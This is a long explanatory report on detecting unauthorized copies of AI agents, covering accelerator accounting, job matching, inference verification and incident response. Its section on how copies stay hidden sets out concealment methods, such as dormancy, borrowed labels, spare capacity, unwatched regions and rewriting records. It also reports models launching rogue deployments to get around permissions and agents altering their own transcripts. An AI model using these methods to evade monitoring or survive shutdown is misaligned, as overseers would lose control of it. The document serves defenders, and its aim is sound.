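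Symantec's findings from October 2026 involve something closer to an autonomous agent. The company ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that in summer 2026 the decoy received the full instructions of an agent designed to carry out cyberattacks for up to 100,000 actions without human approval. People built this agent and were trying to run it on other people's models, so this is not a case of an AI system escaping or deciding to copy itself.

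The decoy did not execute the agent's tools, so the instructions are evidence of what the agent's makers wanted it to do, but not of how well it worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers were involved or how many victims they compromised.

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the operators sent the decoy their entire working prompt, with about 74 tool definitions, because they expected a real model to act on it. A provider that received and kept such a prompt could search for the same text under other accounts.

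Network addresses were less useful. A second request arrived the next day from a different address. In all, the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, or at most about 13 per address on average. A rule that flagged only heavy use from one address would have missed much of this traffic. The total includes everyone who probed the decoy, so it doesn't show how active this agent was.

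The findings also show a weakness in the plan to watch a few large providers. According to Help Net Security, the agent's targets included model servers that organizations run themselves and leave open to the internet. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent Hijacking Exposed AI Backends to Power Offensive Operations* describes three other operators who used the company's decoy servers this way between March and May 2026. A client copy that used such a server would contact an address that is on nobody's list of model providers. The server's owner could log the calls, but someone who left a server open by accident is probably not checking for them.

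Symantec's decoy had no legitimate users, so every request it received was worth examining. A hospital can do the same on a small scale by leaving a decoy API key among the files its agents can read and approving no one to use it. Even a single call with that key would need an explanation. The key would not catch a copy that never tried it, perhaps because it already had the original agent's credential.

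## Accounting for accelerator time

A full copy runs its own model, so it leaves nothing in a model provider's logs. But it occupies accelerators, and the owner of a large fleet has good commercial reasons to know what each one is doing. An AI developer or cloud provider can therefore look for full copies by subtracting the accelerator time it can explain from the total it had.

### The fleet balance

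For any period, the books should satisfy

available accelerator-hours = approved jobs + idle time + faults and maintenance + residual

where an accelerator-hour is one accelerator for one hour. A developer with 10,000 accelerators has 10,000 × 168 = 1,680,000 accelerator-hours in a week. Its books might look like this, with invented figures:

| Term | Accelerator-hours | Share | Where the figure comes from |
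|---|---|---|---|
| Approved jobs | 1,428,000 | 85% | The scheduler's job records, matched to approvals |
| Idle time | 168,000 | 10% | Counters on the chips, and power readings |
| Faults and maintenance | 75,600 | 4.5% | Health checks and repair tickets |
| Residual | 8,400 | 0.5% | Whatever is left |

Large AI chips usually come in servers of eight. One such server running all week uses 1,344 accelerator-hours, or 0.08 percent of the fleet's total, so the residual in the table could hide six of them. If managers accept a discrepancy of up to 1 percent, they could miss 16,800 hours, enough for twelve servers. A copy may not need a whole server, since a 140-gigabyte model just fits on two 80-gigabyte chips, or 0.02 percent of the fleet.

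Getting the tolerance far below 1 percent would be hard, because ordinary operations generate unexplained time. Suppose a training run on 4,000 accelerators fails and the scheduler takes ten minutes to detect the crash. The delay adds up to 667 accelerator-hours, about half of what a server with eight accelerators uses in a week.

### Schedulers, counters and power meters

A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, is software that decides which job gets which machines. When an engineer submits a job, the scheduler assigns it free accelerators and records who submitted it, which servers it was given, and when it started and ended. Multiplying the number of accelerators by the job's duration gives the allocated accelerator time.

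The scheduler accepts a job from any identity with permission to submit one, including an agent's. Its total hours therefore cover all submitted jobs, and someone has to match each job to an approval before counting its hours as approved.

Idle time needs to be measured directly. If it is calculated by subtracting job and repair hours from available hours, no hours are ever left unexplained, and the time a server spends running an unauthorized copy is recorded as idle. Repair hours can hide a copy in the same way, because a repair ticket shows that someone took a server out of service, but the server may still be switched on.

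Counters on the accelerators provide the missing measurement. Nvidia's standard utilization figure is the percentage of time during which at least one program was running on the chip, so a chip doing very little work can show 100 percent. More detailed counters show how much of the chip was active and how much memory was in use. Memory use is especially helpful for finding a full copy, because the software that runs a model normally keeps the weights loaded between requests. An idle copy may show almost no activity while holding 140 gigabytes in memory.

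Power readings are cruder, but they can come from a meter in the server's power supply or rack that software on the server can't reach. Suppose an eight-chip server draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 8 when busy. The server's own meter would show the difference clearly. The meter for the whole building might read 9 megawatts, so the extra 6 kilowatts would add only 0.07 percent and be lost among changes in cooling and workload. A copy that serves only itself may also draw much less than the maximum, because a chip producing text for one user spends most of its time waiting for data from its memory.

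### Why allocated time differs from time used

A job that reserves 64 accelerators for ten hours is allocated 640 accelerator-hours, even if the chips are sometimes idle while they wait for data, results from other chips or an engineer's input. If the chips were active for only 60 percent of that time, the counters would show 384 accelerator-hours of use.

This makes comparing fleet totals nearly useless. Suppose the scheduler allocated 1,428,000 hours and the counters recorded 1,000,000 hours of activity. An unauthorized server adds 1,344 hours to the second figure, which is still far below the first. The extra hours go unnoticed because hundreds of thousands of allocated hours went unused elsewhere.

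Both measurements are still useful. Allocated time shows who was entitled to use a chip, and time used shows whether the chip was doing anything. An investigator looking for a full copy needs to compare the two on each server to find any with time used but no allocated time.

### Matching every server to a job

The developer in the example has 1,250 servers. For each one, staff can ask which approved job it was running in a given hour. If there was none, the counters and the power meter should both show that it was idle. Five invented cases show what the comparison can turn up:

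| Server | Scheduler or repair record | Accelerator memory in use | Power | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved training job | Nearly full | 8 kW | As expected |
| B | Free | Almost none | 2 kW | Idle |
| C | Free | 150 GB | 3.5 kW | A model is running with no job |
| D | Under repair | Almost none | 7.8 kW | A repair test, or false counter readings |
| E | Job ended two days ago | 150 GB | 2.1 kW | Leftovers from a crashed job, or a waiting copy |

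Adding up accelerator time with a 1 percent tolerance would have missed server C. Matching reveals it at once, and would do so equally well in a fleet of a million accelerators. The main advantage of matching is that the size of the fleet no longer determines how small a copy must be to escape notice.

More servers mean more false alarms. In a week, 1,250 servers produce 210,000 server-hours to check. If 0.1 percent of them fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a slow clock or a program that keeps running after its job ends, staff have 210 cases to explain. Ignoring mismatches shorter than four hours would probably remove most of the innocent ones, but it would also miss the case Redwood Research worries about, in which an AI gets ten GPUs for one hour and uses them to arrange something more lasting. Those ten accelerator-hours are about 0.0006 percent of the fleet's weekly total.

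Matching also misses a copy that runs inside an approved job, because the approval accounts for the server. It would probably have missed ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency on GPUs meant for its own training, because ROME's server was assigned to a job with an owner.

### Client copies on shared model servers

A client copy needs no accelerators of its own. A model server holds one set of weights and answers many users at once, grouping their requests into batches so that each pass through the weights processes several requests. The server adds a client copy's request to the next batch, so the scheduler still lists the same approved job on the same machines.

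The copy's only effect is a slightly heavier load on the developer's servers. The very active agent in Bollinger and colleagues' estimate produces about 58 tokens a second. If the developer runs 100 servers that can each produce 5,000 tokens a second across all users, such a copy uses about 0.01 percent of their capacity. Demand from ordinary users changes by far more than that within a few minutes.

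The developer can still compare totals for these servers, but in tokens instead of hours. Each server counts the tokens it produces, and the gateway in front of the servers counts the tokens it passes to each approved caller. The two totals should agree closely after allowing for canceled requests. A caller that bypasses the gateway raises only the servers' count. A caller that uses an approved caller's credential at the gateway raises both counts, so the developer needs the call logs to find it.

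### How Anthropic rates compute monitoring

Anthropic has published the only detailed assessment by an AI developer in this area. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated as weak the safeguard of staff happening to notice unwanted use, which is less systematic than a fleet balance.

Those staff do have a reason to look when chips are scarce, since somebody whose job is waiting may well ask who is using a particular server. They have less reason when a tenth of the fleet is idle, as in the example, and losing eight chips out of 10,000 would not lengthen anyone's wait by much.

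The February report also depends on people watching the model. Among the circumstances it lists that could undermine its conclusions is the deployment of a new model when fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from the same month, put the overall risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic could reach a reassuring conclusion despite the weak rating for compute monitoring because it relied more on evidence that the model was unlikely to attempt sabotage.

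Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on a more capable model called Claude Mythos Preview, repeats the February paragraph on compute monitoring and keeps the same rating. But it downgrades the model's likely lack of inclination to launch a rogue deployment from a moderate mitigating factor to a weak one. Anthropic thought it at least somewhat plausible that Mythos Preview would launch one to finish a task, for example to get around permissions or a rate limit.

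The update adds a new moderate factor, that the model would probably not use such a deployment for anything harmful. It also makes a longer argument in which compute monitoring plays a small part. A copy that runs for months has to get past safeguards that Anthropic has not yet built, and each attempt to avoid them gives security staff, or someone who notices the accelerator use, another chance to catch it. Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview could act coherently and covertly for that long. This argument is reasonable for copies that need months to do harm, but the update says that a short delay in detecting faster attacks, such as stealing the weights, could be very damaging.

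Whoever starts an unauthorized copy to get around a rate limit would have no particular reason to hide it. Matching servers to jobs should work well for finding such a copy, because it would probably run as an ordinary process on an ordinary server, with no approval to explain it.

Anthropic published its next company-wide report on August 14, covering events up to July 15. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, says that a persistent rogue internal deployment was still one of eight routes to such harm.

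In that summary, Anthropic explains why it expected to stop most attempts. For reversible harms, it argues that a misaligned model would make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic was monitoring, and that staff would detect at least one and then stop the rest. It treats rogue deployments and self-exfiltration separately, as the likely routes to irreversible harm, but concludes that it would probably stop those in time too.

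The argument from repeated attempts is less helpful against a copy, which may need only one successful launch. If monitoring has an independent 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, it will catch at least one of 20 attempts about 88 percent of the time, but a single launch only 10 percent of the time. Accelerator records offer another chance to detect a full copy every hour it runs, but those chances are far from independent. If staff overlook a server because it is missing from their list, they will overlook it again an hour later for the same reason.

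thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is skeptical of much of this reasoning. He accepts that a rogue deployment that met Anthropic's demanding definition would probably be noticed, but sees an obvious catch, presumably that a smaller or shorter one would not meet it. He also quotes a plan that would bring Anthropic closer to proper accounting. Before its models double the pace of AI progress, the company intends to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development activity and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. If those logs include the scheduler's records and the chips' counters, Anthropic would have most of what it needs to match each server to a job.

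On August 31, after several incidents in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic described more immediate changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It was building controls on its internal inference so that employees could not accidentally run agents with weaker safeguards than the ones it had just introduced. The stated aim is to prevent accidents, but if every internal inference request had to pass these controls, they could also stop a client copy that tried to use a model server without the usual safeguards.

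Several other changes in the post make a copy harder to start. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and a full copy would need those weights. It required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, so a client copy would need an identity that the model server accepts. It also expanded what it records on individual machines, to make unexpected behavior visible as it happens. The changes do not include accelerator accounting. They probably do more to prevent copies than better accounting would, but they don't show whether a copy was already running before they took effect.

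### What a cloud provider can infer about a workload

A cloud provider could draw up the same balance for its own fleet, but most of the approved jobs would belong to its customers. The provider knows which account rents each server but does not normally know what the customer has approved, and its privacy commitments may prevent it from inspecting what is on the server.

From outside, the cloud provider can still see how many accelerators the customer rents and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data they exchange with each other and the internet. Training a large model has a recognizable pattern. Thousands of accelerators work in sync for weeks and exchange large amounts of data after each step to combine their results, so power and network traffic rise and fall regularly. Inference is more irregular because it depends on when requests arrive. A small inference job may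 run on a single server and exchange almost nothing with other servers.

A classifier trained on these signals might become very good at telling training from inference, but it would do little to find an unauthorized copy. Suppose a provider has 20,000 servers on which customers run language models, and five of them run unauthorized copies. A perfect detector of language-model inference would flag all 20,000 without showing which five run the copies.

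If an account that has never used accelerators suddenly rents eight, the provider can automatically message the account's registered owner to ask about the rental, and might learn that nobody there knows about it. The message has to go to a person through a channel that the agent does not control, since many agents can read and answer email.

Large training runs use far more accelerator time than small inference jobs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training a model. If an accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching that threshold in 90 days takes about 32,000 accelerators. A single server with eight of these accelerators would need about a thousand years.

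Random inspection is much less likely to find a small unauthorized copy than a large training run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could sample chips and check the snapshots against a developer's training records. If 32,000 of a million chips are working on a secret training run, a random sample of 100 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If a copy is running on eight of the million, the chance is 0.08 percent, and inspectors would have to examine about 312,000 chips to raise it to 95 percent.

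### Identity checks on customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks must verify who their customers are before opening an account. Providers would also have had to report certain large training runs by those customers.

Such checks could hinder a full copy that has left its developer's systems and needs to rent accelerators in its own name. It would have to produce a plausible person or company, with documents and a means of payment. According to Anthropic's February report, a model in that position would probably have trouble funding itself, and money alone won't get it past an identity check.

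The provider's choice of threshold greatly affects which copies a rule covers. At $3 per accelerator-hour, a copy running on eight accelerators costs about $17,500 a month, and one running on two costs about $4,400. A rule that applies to purchases above $10,000 a month would cover only the first. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 would cover both, but it would also cover many students and small companies, and the rule would start to resemble a check on every customer who rents an accelerator.

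None of this affects a copy in an account that already belongs to somebody else. If an agent starts a server in the hospital's account, the provider has already verified the hospital's identity and has a record of it paying its bills. The same is true of another company if the agent uses credentials stolen from it. A verified contact is still useful because an investigator who finds a suspicious server knows whom to call.

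### Checking that inference is what it claims to be

A different line of research tries to verify inference directly, by checking that a server's recorded answers came from the model its operator claims to run. The server keeps each prompt, the answer and the random numbers it used to choose each next word. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model then reruns a sample of the prompts with the same random numbers and compares the results with the recorded answers.

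The verifier's results won't always match the originals exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and even the same chip can do so when it processes a request in a different batch. The verifier has to allow for these small discrepancies while still detecting answers that came from another model. Checking the answers takes much less accelerator time than producing them did, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its words in parallel instead of one at a time.

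Random sampling is a good way to detect widespread falsification. If 1 percent of the recorded answers are false, checking a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming the check detects every false answer it examines.

But a full copy has no reason to put its own answers in those records, so every recorded answer may be genuine even while the copy is running. To find it, the verifier would also have to check whether the recorded work accounts for all of the server's time. Suppose a server was busy for 150 hours in a week, and the verifier estimates that the recorded answers would have taken 140. The other ten hours are a residual for that server, rather than for a whole fleet.

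The residual is more informative when the estimate is more accurate. The time an answer takes varies with the length of the prompt, the other requests in the batch and whether the server could reuse earlier work. If the estimate of 140 hours could be wrong by 10 percent in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from 126 to 154 hours, and the ten unexplained hours are not evidence of a copy. If the error is at most 2 percent, at least seven of those hours still need an explanation.

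## How copies can stay hidden inside legitimate workloads

Every method described so far compares what is measured with what is expected. A copy escapes notice when the two agree, which can happen by accident or because an agent has chosen to run where it will attract little attention. Each form of concealment makes some records less useful, but leaves others intact and limits what the copy can do.

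| How the copy blends in | Records that become uninformative | Records that still contain a trace | Cost to the agent | What defenders can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses little compared with normal variation | Organization-wide bills and totals | Counts for a single account, key or machine | Speed: it can take few steps a day | Measure small units separately and learn what is normal for each |
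| It carries an approved workload's label | Tags, names and tickets | The creation request in the audit log; the machine's connections | Reach: anything outside the label's purpose looks odd | Tie each approval to one resource and check what that resource does |
| It uses spare capacity inside an approved job | The bill and the scheduler's job list | Activity recorded on the host machine; model calls | Reliability: it stops when the job stops | Record activity from outside the job |
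| It lies dormant | Bills, call logs and accelerator counters | Lists of files, snapshots and timers; the eventual restart | Speed and reliability: it does nothing until it wakes, and its keys may have expired | Put end dates on keys, backups and timers |
| It runs where the organization has no records | The organization's own inventory and logs | Other parties' records, such as the model provider's | Reach: it loses easy access to the organization's systems | Close unused regions, extend monitoring and arrange to share records |

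An agent can combine several of these methods, but each one further limits what the copy can do. A slow copy that runs under a backup server's label, and only while that server is idle, has little time to work and few permissions.

### Small amounts of extra work

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, puts a limit on how much extra work a server can do unnoticed. Anumula, Yardi and Ravi (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations*, consider a server that is supposed to run only one customer's jobs, but whose operator secretly runs extra jobs for someone else. After each busy period, a stretch in which the server always has work, the operator reports either the number of jobs served or the length of the period. Over *n* busy periods, the operator can hide a number of extra jobs proportional to √*n*. If the number grows any faster, the customer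 can eventually detect them almost without error.

The square root comes from the way random variation adds up. If each period contains *a* extra jobs on average, *n* periods contain *a* × *n* extra jobs, but the random variation in the total grows only in proportion to √*n*. The extra jobs therefore become easier to detect as *n* grows, unless *a* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Suppose the server is busy half the time, and the customer's best test does only 10 percentage points better than guessing. By Anumula and colleagues' formula for job counts, a hidden user could then add about 49 jobs to 20,000 legitimate ones over 10,000 busy periods, or about 490 to two million over a million periods. The hidden share falls from about 0.25 percent to 0.025 percent, so the longer the customer watches, the less a hidden user can do per day. A copy that works at a steady pace will eventually stand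 out, though this may take years if the total is as noisy as the hospital's whole cloud bill.

The theorem assumes that the customer knows exactly how many jobs to expect when nobody is cheating. A hospital doesn't know this, because its workload changes with staffing, holidays and flu season. A related problem is how to send hidden messages. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists a watcher's uncertainty about normal conditions among the things that can let a sender keep sending such messages at a constant rate.

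Earlier research overstated how much this helps the hidden party. In *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, He, Yan and colleagues (2016) studied a radio operator listening for a faint signal in background noise. Earlier work had judged the operator's performance at the worst possible noise level, while He and colleagues averaged over the likely levels. If the operator knows the noise level to within a factor of 1.1 either way, the older method implies that a signal with up to 19 percent of the usual noise power is safe from detection. Under He and colleagues' formula, the signal must stay below 2 percent to keep the operator from doing more than 10 percentage points better than guessing. Halving the uncertainty roughly halves that limit.

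The radio figures don't apply to cloud records, but they suggest that defenders gain a lot by predicting normal activity more precisely. The hospital could predict its agent's model calls from the number of operations on the theatre list. If the agent normally makes 30 calls per operation, a day with 40 operations should produce about 1,200 calls. This removes the variation between busy and quiet days, as long as the surgical staff, and not the agent, count the operations.

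### Approved labels and spare capacity

A false label misleads anyone who compares names, but it doesn't change what the program has to do. Canale and Soulis compared the evidence that two agents left on one laptop. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, left traces in all six categories they examined, including its installation, settings and history. A short homemade script left traces in only two, its connection to a model and the commands it ran. Those two are the hardest for an agent to do without. However, an agent whose model runs on the same machine doesn't need an outside connection to reach it, and some agents act without starting a separate command program.

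A copy running under a borrowed label can also limit itself to the activity expected of a workload with that label. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that an agent working inside an institution would try to resemble a legitimate systems engineer. He thought the most visible signs would be access to parts of the system that nobody had used before, or new kinds of requests within a short time. The hospital could check for both if its approval listed the systems a workload needs.

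A copy that runs inside an approved job doesn't need its own label. In *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server*, Jiang, Nain and Towsley (2020) analyze a user who secretly runs jobs on another customer's server when it becomes idle. The customer sees only when his own jobs arrive and finish. In most of their analysis, a hidden job must run to completion once started, so it sometimes delays the customer's next job, and these delays can reveal it.

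Longer jobs cause more delay and are harder to hide. If the lengths of the customer's and the hidden user's jobs both follow a standard type of random distribution, the hidden user can again insert a number of jobs proportional to √*n* over *n* busy periods, provided those jobs average less than twice the length of the customer's. If they average four times the length, the number grows only with the fourth root of *n*. Ignoring constants, that is about 10 jobs over 10,000 busy periods instead of about 100.

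Jiang and colleagues also point out that hidden jobs do not affect the customer's jobs if they give way as soon as a legitimate job arrives. Response times would not reveal such hidden jobs, however closely they were studied. A record of when the server was busy would reveal them by showing activity while the customer had no jobs running. The hospital should therefore monitor the machine itself as well as the performance of its approved software.

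Bollinger and colleagues describe a suitable record, in which software in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can log each program that starts and each file it opens. An agent that edits its own log does not change this record. An agent with administrator rights might be able to turn the recording off, so the machine should send entries elsewhere immediately, and staff should treat an unexplained gap as an alarm.

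### Waiting, and running out of sight

A dormant copy avoids nearly every measurement of use, but it depends on its surroundings staying the same. Its keys have to remain valid, its timer has to survive maintenance, and the model it uses has to stay available. If routine changes have a 5 percent chance each month of breaking something it needs, it has about a 54 percent chance of still working after a year. Defenders can lower those odds by replacing keys, rebuilding machines from approved files and deleting old backups. This works even against copies they have not found, though an organization that needs old backups to recover from a disaster cannot delete them all.

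Some cloud regions have no useful records even while a copy is running. The US nonprofit research organization MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that intruders have used. Its entry *Unused/Unsupported Cloud Regions* says that intruders may create machines in regions a customer does not watch, and that some regions lack the provider's more advanced detection services. Palo Alto Networks' *Compute activity in dormant cloud region* describes an alert for such activity. The company rates the alert's severity as only "informational", which seems too low for a hospital that has approved nothing in that region.

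In April 2024, MITRE discovered that intruders had broken into one of its research networks. SC Media's *MITRE shares lessons on VMware rogue VMs used in its own cyberattack* explains that the intruders had administrator access to the physical servers running MITRE's virtual machines. They created several machines directly on those servers, bypassing the central management console, so the machines never appeared in the console's inventory. An investigator could have checked every entry in that inventory against an approval and found nothing wrong.

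The physical servers still had traces of the machines. MITRE's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024) offers scripts from MITRE and the security firm CrowdStrike that other organizations can use to detect the same activity. MITRE ATT&CK's *Hide Artifacts* recommends checking servers for virtual machine files that are missing from the central inventory. Defenders can do this only on physical servers they control. In a public cloud, the provider controls the servers, so customers have to rely on its list of virtual machines. Customers can still have the same problem one level up, for example if someone starts a container on a Kubernetes machine without going through Kubernetes.

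### Records that an agent can write

The MITRE intruders avoided the inventory without having to alter it, but an agent that administers systems may be able to write the records that people use to check it. Suppose the hospital lets its scheduling agent manage its own servers. The agent creates machines, labels them, closes the tickets that requested them and runs the script that compares machines with tickets. If it starts a copy, the copy's label and ticket can match. Agents have tampered with records in a similar way before, as some of those involved in the Hugging Face attack altered their own transcripts.

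Bookkeepers have long handled this problem through separation of duties, in which the clerk who writes the checks should not also reconcile the bank statement. In a cloud system, this means that no single identity can make a change, approve it and keep the record of it. The hospital's agent could request a machine, a manager could approve it, and a security team could hold the logs and run the comparison. The separation fails if one administrator account controls all three roles, or if the manager and the security team each use an assistant that runs under the agent's credentials.

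AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* recommends collecting logs in a single account that security teams can monitor. An agent with no permissions in that account cannot rewrite past entries, but it may still be able to stop new ones at the source. A simple safeguard is an independent program that makes a harmless request in every account each hour. If the expected log entry does not arrive, someone should investigate.

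Approvals need similar protection. A named person should confirm each one through a channel the agent cannot write to, such as a phone call, and should say what the machine is for. A hospital with too many approvals to confirm could call about a random tenth of them. An agent that forged one approval would then have a 10 percent chance of being caught, and one that forged three would have about a 27 percent chance. These calls can catch forgeries, but they don't help if the person approved something without reading it. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees warned that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful. Asking staff for fewer, more specific confirmations would probably work better than asking them to click "approve" a hundred times a day.

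The last safeguard is to compare records that different parties keep, such as the gateway's and the model provider's counts of requests. The protection depends mainly on how many separate parties would have to be deceived, so five dashboards that read from one log offer no more protection than one.

Independent records can share a false assumption, for example if an administrator approved a machine for backup logs without knowing that it would run a copy. Anumula and colleagues' theorem assumes that the customer's statistics are true, but the operator who supplies them is also secretly serving extra jobs.

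### Lessons from cryptominers and spies

The best-documented hidden workloads are cryptocurrency miners that criminals run on other people's cloud accounts. AWS describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. The attackers used stolen credentials with broad administrator rights and had miners running within ten minutes of first access. They created 14 autoscaling groups, each with a target of 20 machines (280 in total) and a maximum of 999. In some attacks, they also created more than 50 groups of containers.

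Activity on this scale is hard to miss. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* notes that miners can use so much of a machine's capacity that it stops responding. MITRE ATT&CK's *Multi-Platform Behavioral Detection for Compute Hijacking* (2025) advises defenders to look for programs that use a lot of computing power for long periods and keep connections open to outside systems, even if someone has renamed the programs. AWS also had the advantage of seeing many customers' accounts, and its engineers discovered the campaign when they found similar techniques in several of them.

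Unlike a cryptocurrency miner, a hidden copy may need little computing power. A miner running at 1 percent of full speed earns only about 1 percent as much, but a spare copy running that slowly is still there when staff shut down the original. A client copy, which calls a model hosted elsewhere, can also leave its machine's processor idle nearly all the time, so it would not trigger an alarm for heavy processor use. If the copy existed in only one account, the provider would not see a pattern across customers either.

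Before starting any machines, the miners checked how many they were allowed to run and tested whether the cloud would accept the request. AWS suggests treating such tests as an early warning in organizations that rarely run them. An agent looking for somewhere to run might leave similar log entries, unless it already knows its permissions from its ordinary work.

A copy that tries to stay hidden is more like a spy. BRICKSTORM, the software used by the intruders at MITRE, also appeared in other organizations. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the US National Security Agency and Canada's Cyber Centre, attributes its use to Chinese state-sponsored groups that wanted long-term access. Google reports that intruders in these cases went undetected for 393 days on average. Many victims had not kept logs for as long as the intruders had been inside, so investigators could not establish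 how the intruders first got in. According to Larsen's *BRICKSTORM*, the intruders often avoided detection by using network appliances and virtualization servers, which often lack security monitoring.

If an agent created a copy and nobody noticed for 393 days, AWS's default 90-day history would have lost the creation request about ten months before the discovery. Keeping audit logs for two years would avoid this, and storage usually costs little compared with an investigation. The 393-day average covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

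An active copy of an agent cannot stay as quiet as a spy's backdoor, which helps defenders. A backdoor can sit almost silent for months because the people directing it do their thinking elsewhere, and it reports to servers they control. An active copy needs either model calls, which a provider usually logs, or accelerators, which are much harder to hide than a small backdoor.

### Whether a careful agent would always win

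There are good reasons to think that a sufficiently careful agent could always stay hidden. Canale and Soulis do not expect a detector on a laptop to find an agent that a determined user with administrator rights is trying to hide. Bollinger and colleagues observe that a capable agent can avoid detection by looking normal. If a copy produces exactly the same records as approved work, no analysis of those records can tell the two apart.

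A copy can produce exactly the same records as a legitimate workload only if it knows what those records are and can do something useful without changing them. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the hidden user can watch the customer's jobs as well as her own and knows how long both kinds usually take. An agent in a hospital would often have to guess which accounts staff check, how long they keep logs and what the model provider counts. To find out, it would have to read settings or test permissions, which may leave log entries. Defenders can make guessing harder by varying when they scan and by keeping some checks outside the systems the agent manages.

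An active copy nearly always leaves traces, but a trace helps only if someone keeps it, has access to it and knows what it should look like. When a copy runs in a stranger's account on a stolen key, a different party may meet each of these conditions.

The traces argument is also weakest for the copies that matter most in a shutdown. A spare copy can serve its purpose without doing anything until the original is gone, so the loss of speed hardly matters. An agent that wanted a copy to carry out a large project in secret would have to accept a much higher risk of detection. Theories of hidden work, like those of Anumula and Jiang and their colleagues, describe how much a copy can do while someone is watching, so they place no limit on how long a file can sit in storage.

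The spare copy may be easier to detect if it starts running after the approved agent has been shut down. While the approved agent was running, the copy's calls could blend in with thousands of legitimate ones. After a complete shutdown, no calls with that agent's keys are approved, and neither are any machines running its software. Even one call would then stand out, provided that staff have stopped every approved instance and still monitor the old keys. A copy with different keys, or with its own model, could still avoid that check.

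## Confirming a suspicion and finding every copy

When unauthorized copies are rare, even a test that seldom makes mistakes can produce almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose an organization has 20,000 workloads, five of which are unauthorized copies, and uses a test that flags 95 percent of copies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. The test would flag about five copies (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and about 200 harmless workloads (0.01 × 19,995), so only about 2 percent of the flagged workloads would be copies.

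Axelsson worked through the same problem for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site that logs a million entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusive entry could wrongly flag only about one harmless entry in 100,000. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would have lost all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false, and in our earlier example 98 percent are false.

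Almost all of the roughly 19,800 workloads that the test does not flag are harmless, so investigators can be very confident that any one of them is harmless but much less confident that all of them are. The chance that the test flags all five copies is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance that it misses at least one.

### Using a second record

A second record can shorten the list if its errors are unrelated to those in the first. Suppose the first test compares machines with approvals, and a second test with the same error rates uses the model provider's call logs. The second test would also flag between four and five of the copies on the list, but only two of the 200 harmless workloads. About 69 percent of the workloads that both tests flag would then be copies.

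The improvement depends on the two tests making their errors independently, but a legitimate machine that looks unusual in one record may look unusual in others too. A forgotten trial, for example, might have no current ticket and also call a model at 3 a.m. If the second test wrongly flags 30 percent of the harmless workloads on the list, 60 of them remain, and only about 7 percent of the workloads still listed are copies.

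Requiring two flags also makes it easier to miss a copy. The chance that both tests flag all five copies is only 60 percent. It is therefore better to use the second record to decide which suspects to check first than to clear the rest. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring signals makes a detector useless. It analyzes policies of waiting before responding. Waiting makes sense when a machine only looks unusual, but not when it is changing drug orders.

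### Isolating a suspect without disrupting the hospital

Some of the harmless suspects will be machines the hospital needs. A standby for the scheduling agent is especially easy to mistake for a hidden copy, because it has the same software and memory as the original and normally does almost nothing. If investigators delete it, the harm will appear only later, when the main system fails and there is nothing to take over.

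The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warns that taking an industrial controller or protection relay offline at the wrong time can create physical danger. It may be safer to keep the industrial process running under control while staff contain the threat.

A phone call to the machine's owner will often confirm or rule out the suspicion. Investigators should ask what the machine is for, when someone last tested it, and what would stop working if it lost its network connection. It is not enough for the owner to recognize the machine, because they may not know what is now running on it.

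If doubt remains, the next step is to save the evidence. In a sequence AWS describes, responders copy the disks, capture the machine's state, and only then isolate it and protect it from accidental deletion. A disk copy does not include the machine's working memory, which may hold an agent's current instructions and short-lived credentials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by agencies from five countries, lists losing this memory among the risks of acting too soon.

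Isolation is safer than deletion because staff can usually reverse it. An automated procedure from AWS saves a machine's network settings, then replaces them with rules that block its traffic, apart from any exceptions staff specify. By default, the procedure only reports the changes it would make. Staff can later use it to restore the old settings, though AWS warns that this may fail and recommends testing the procedure outside live systems first.

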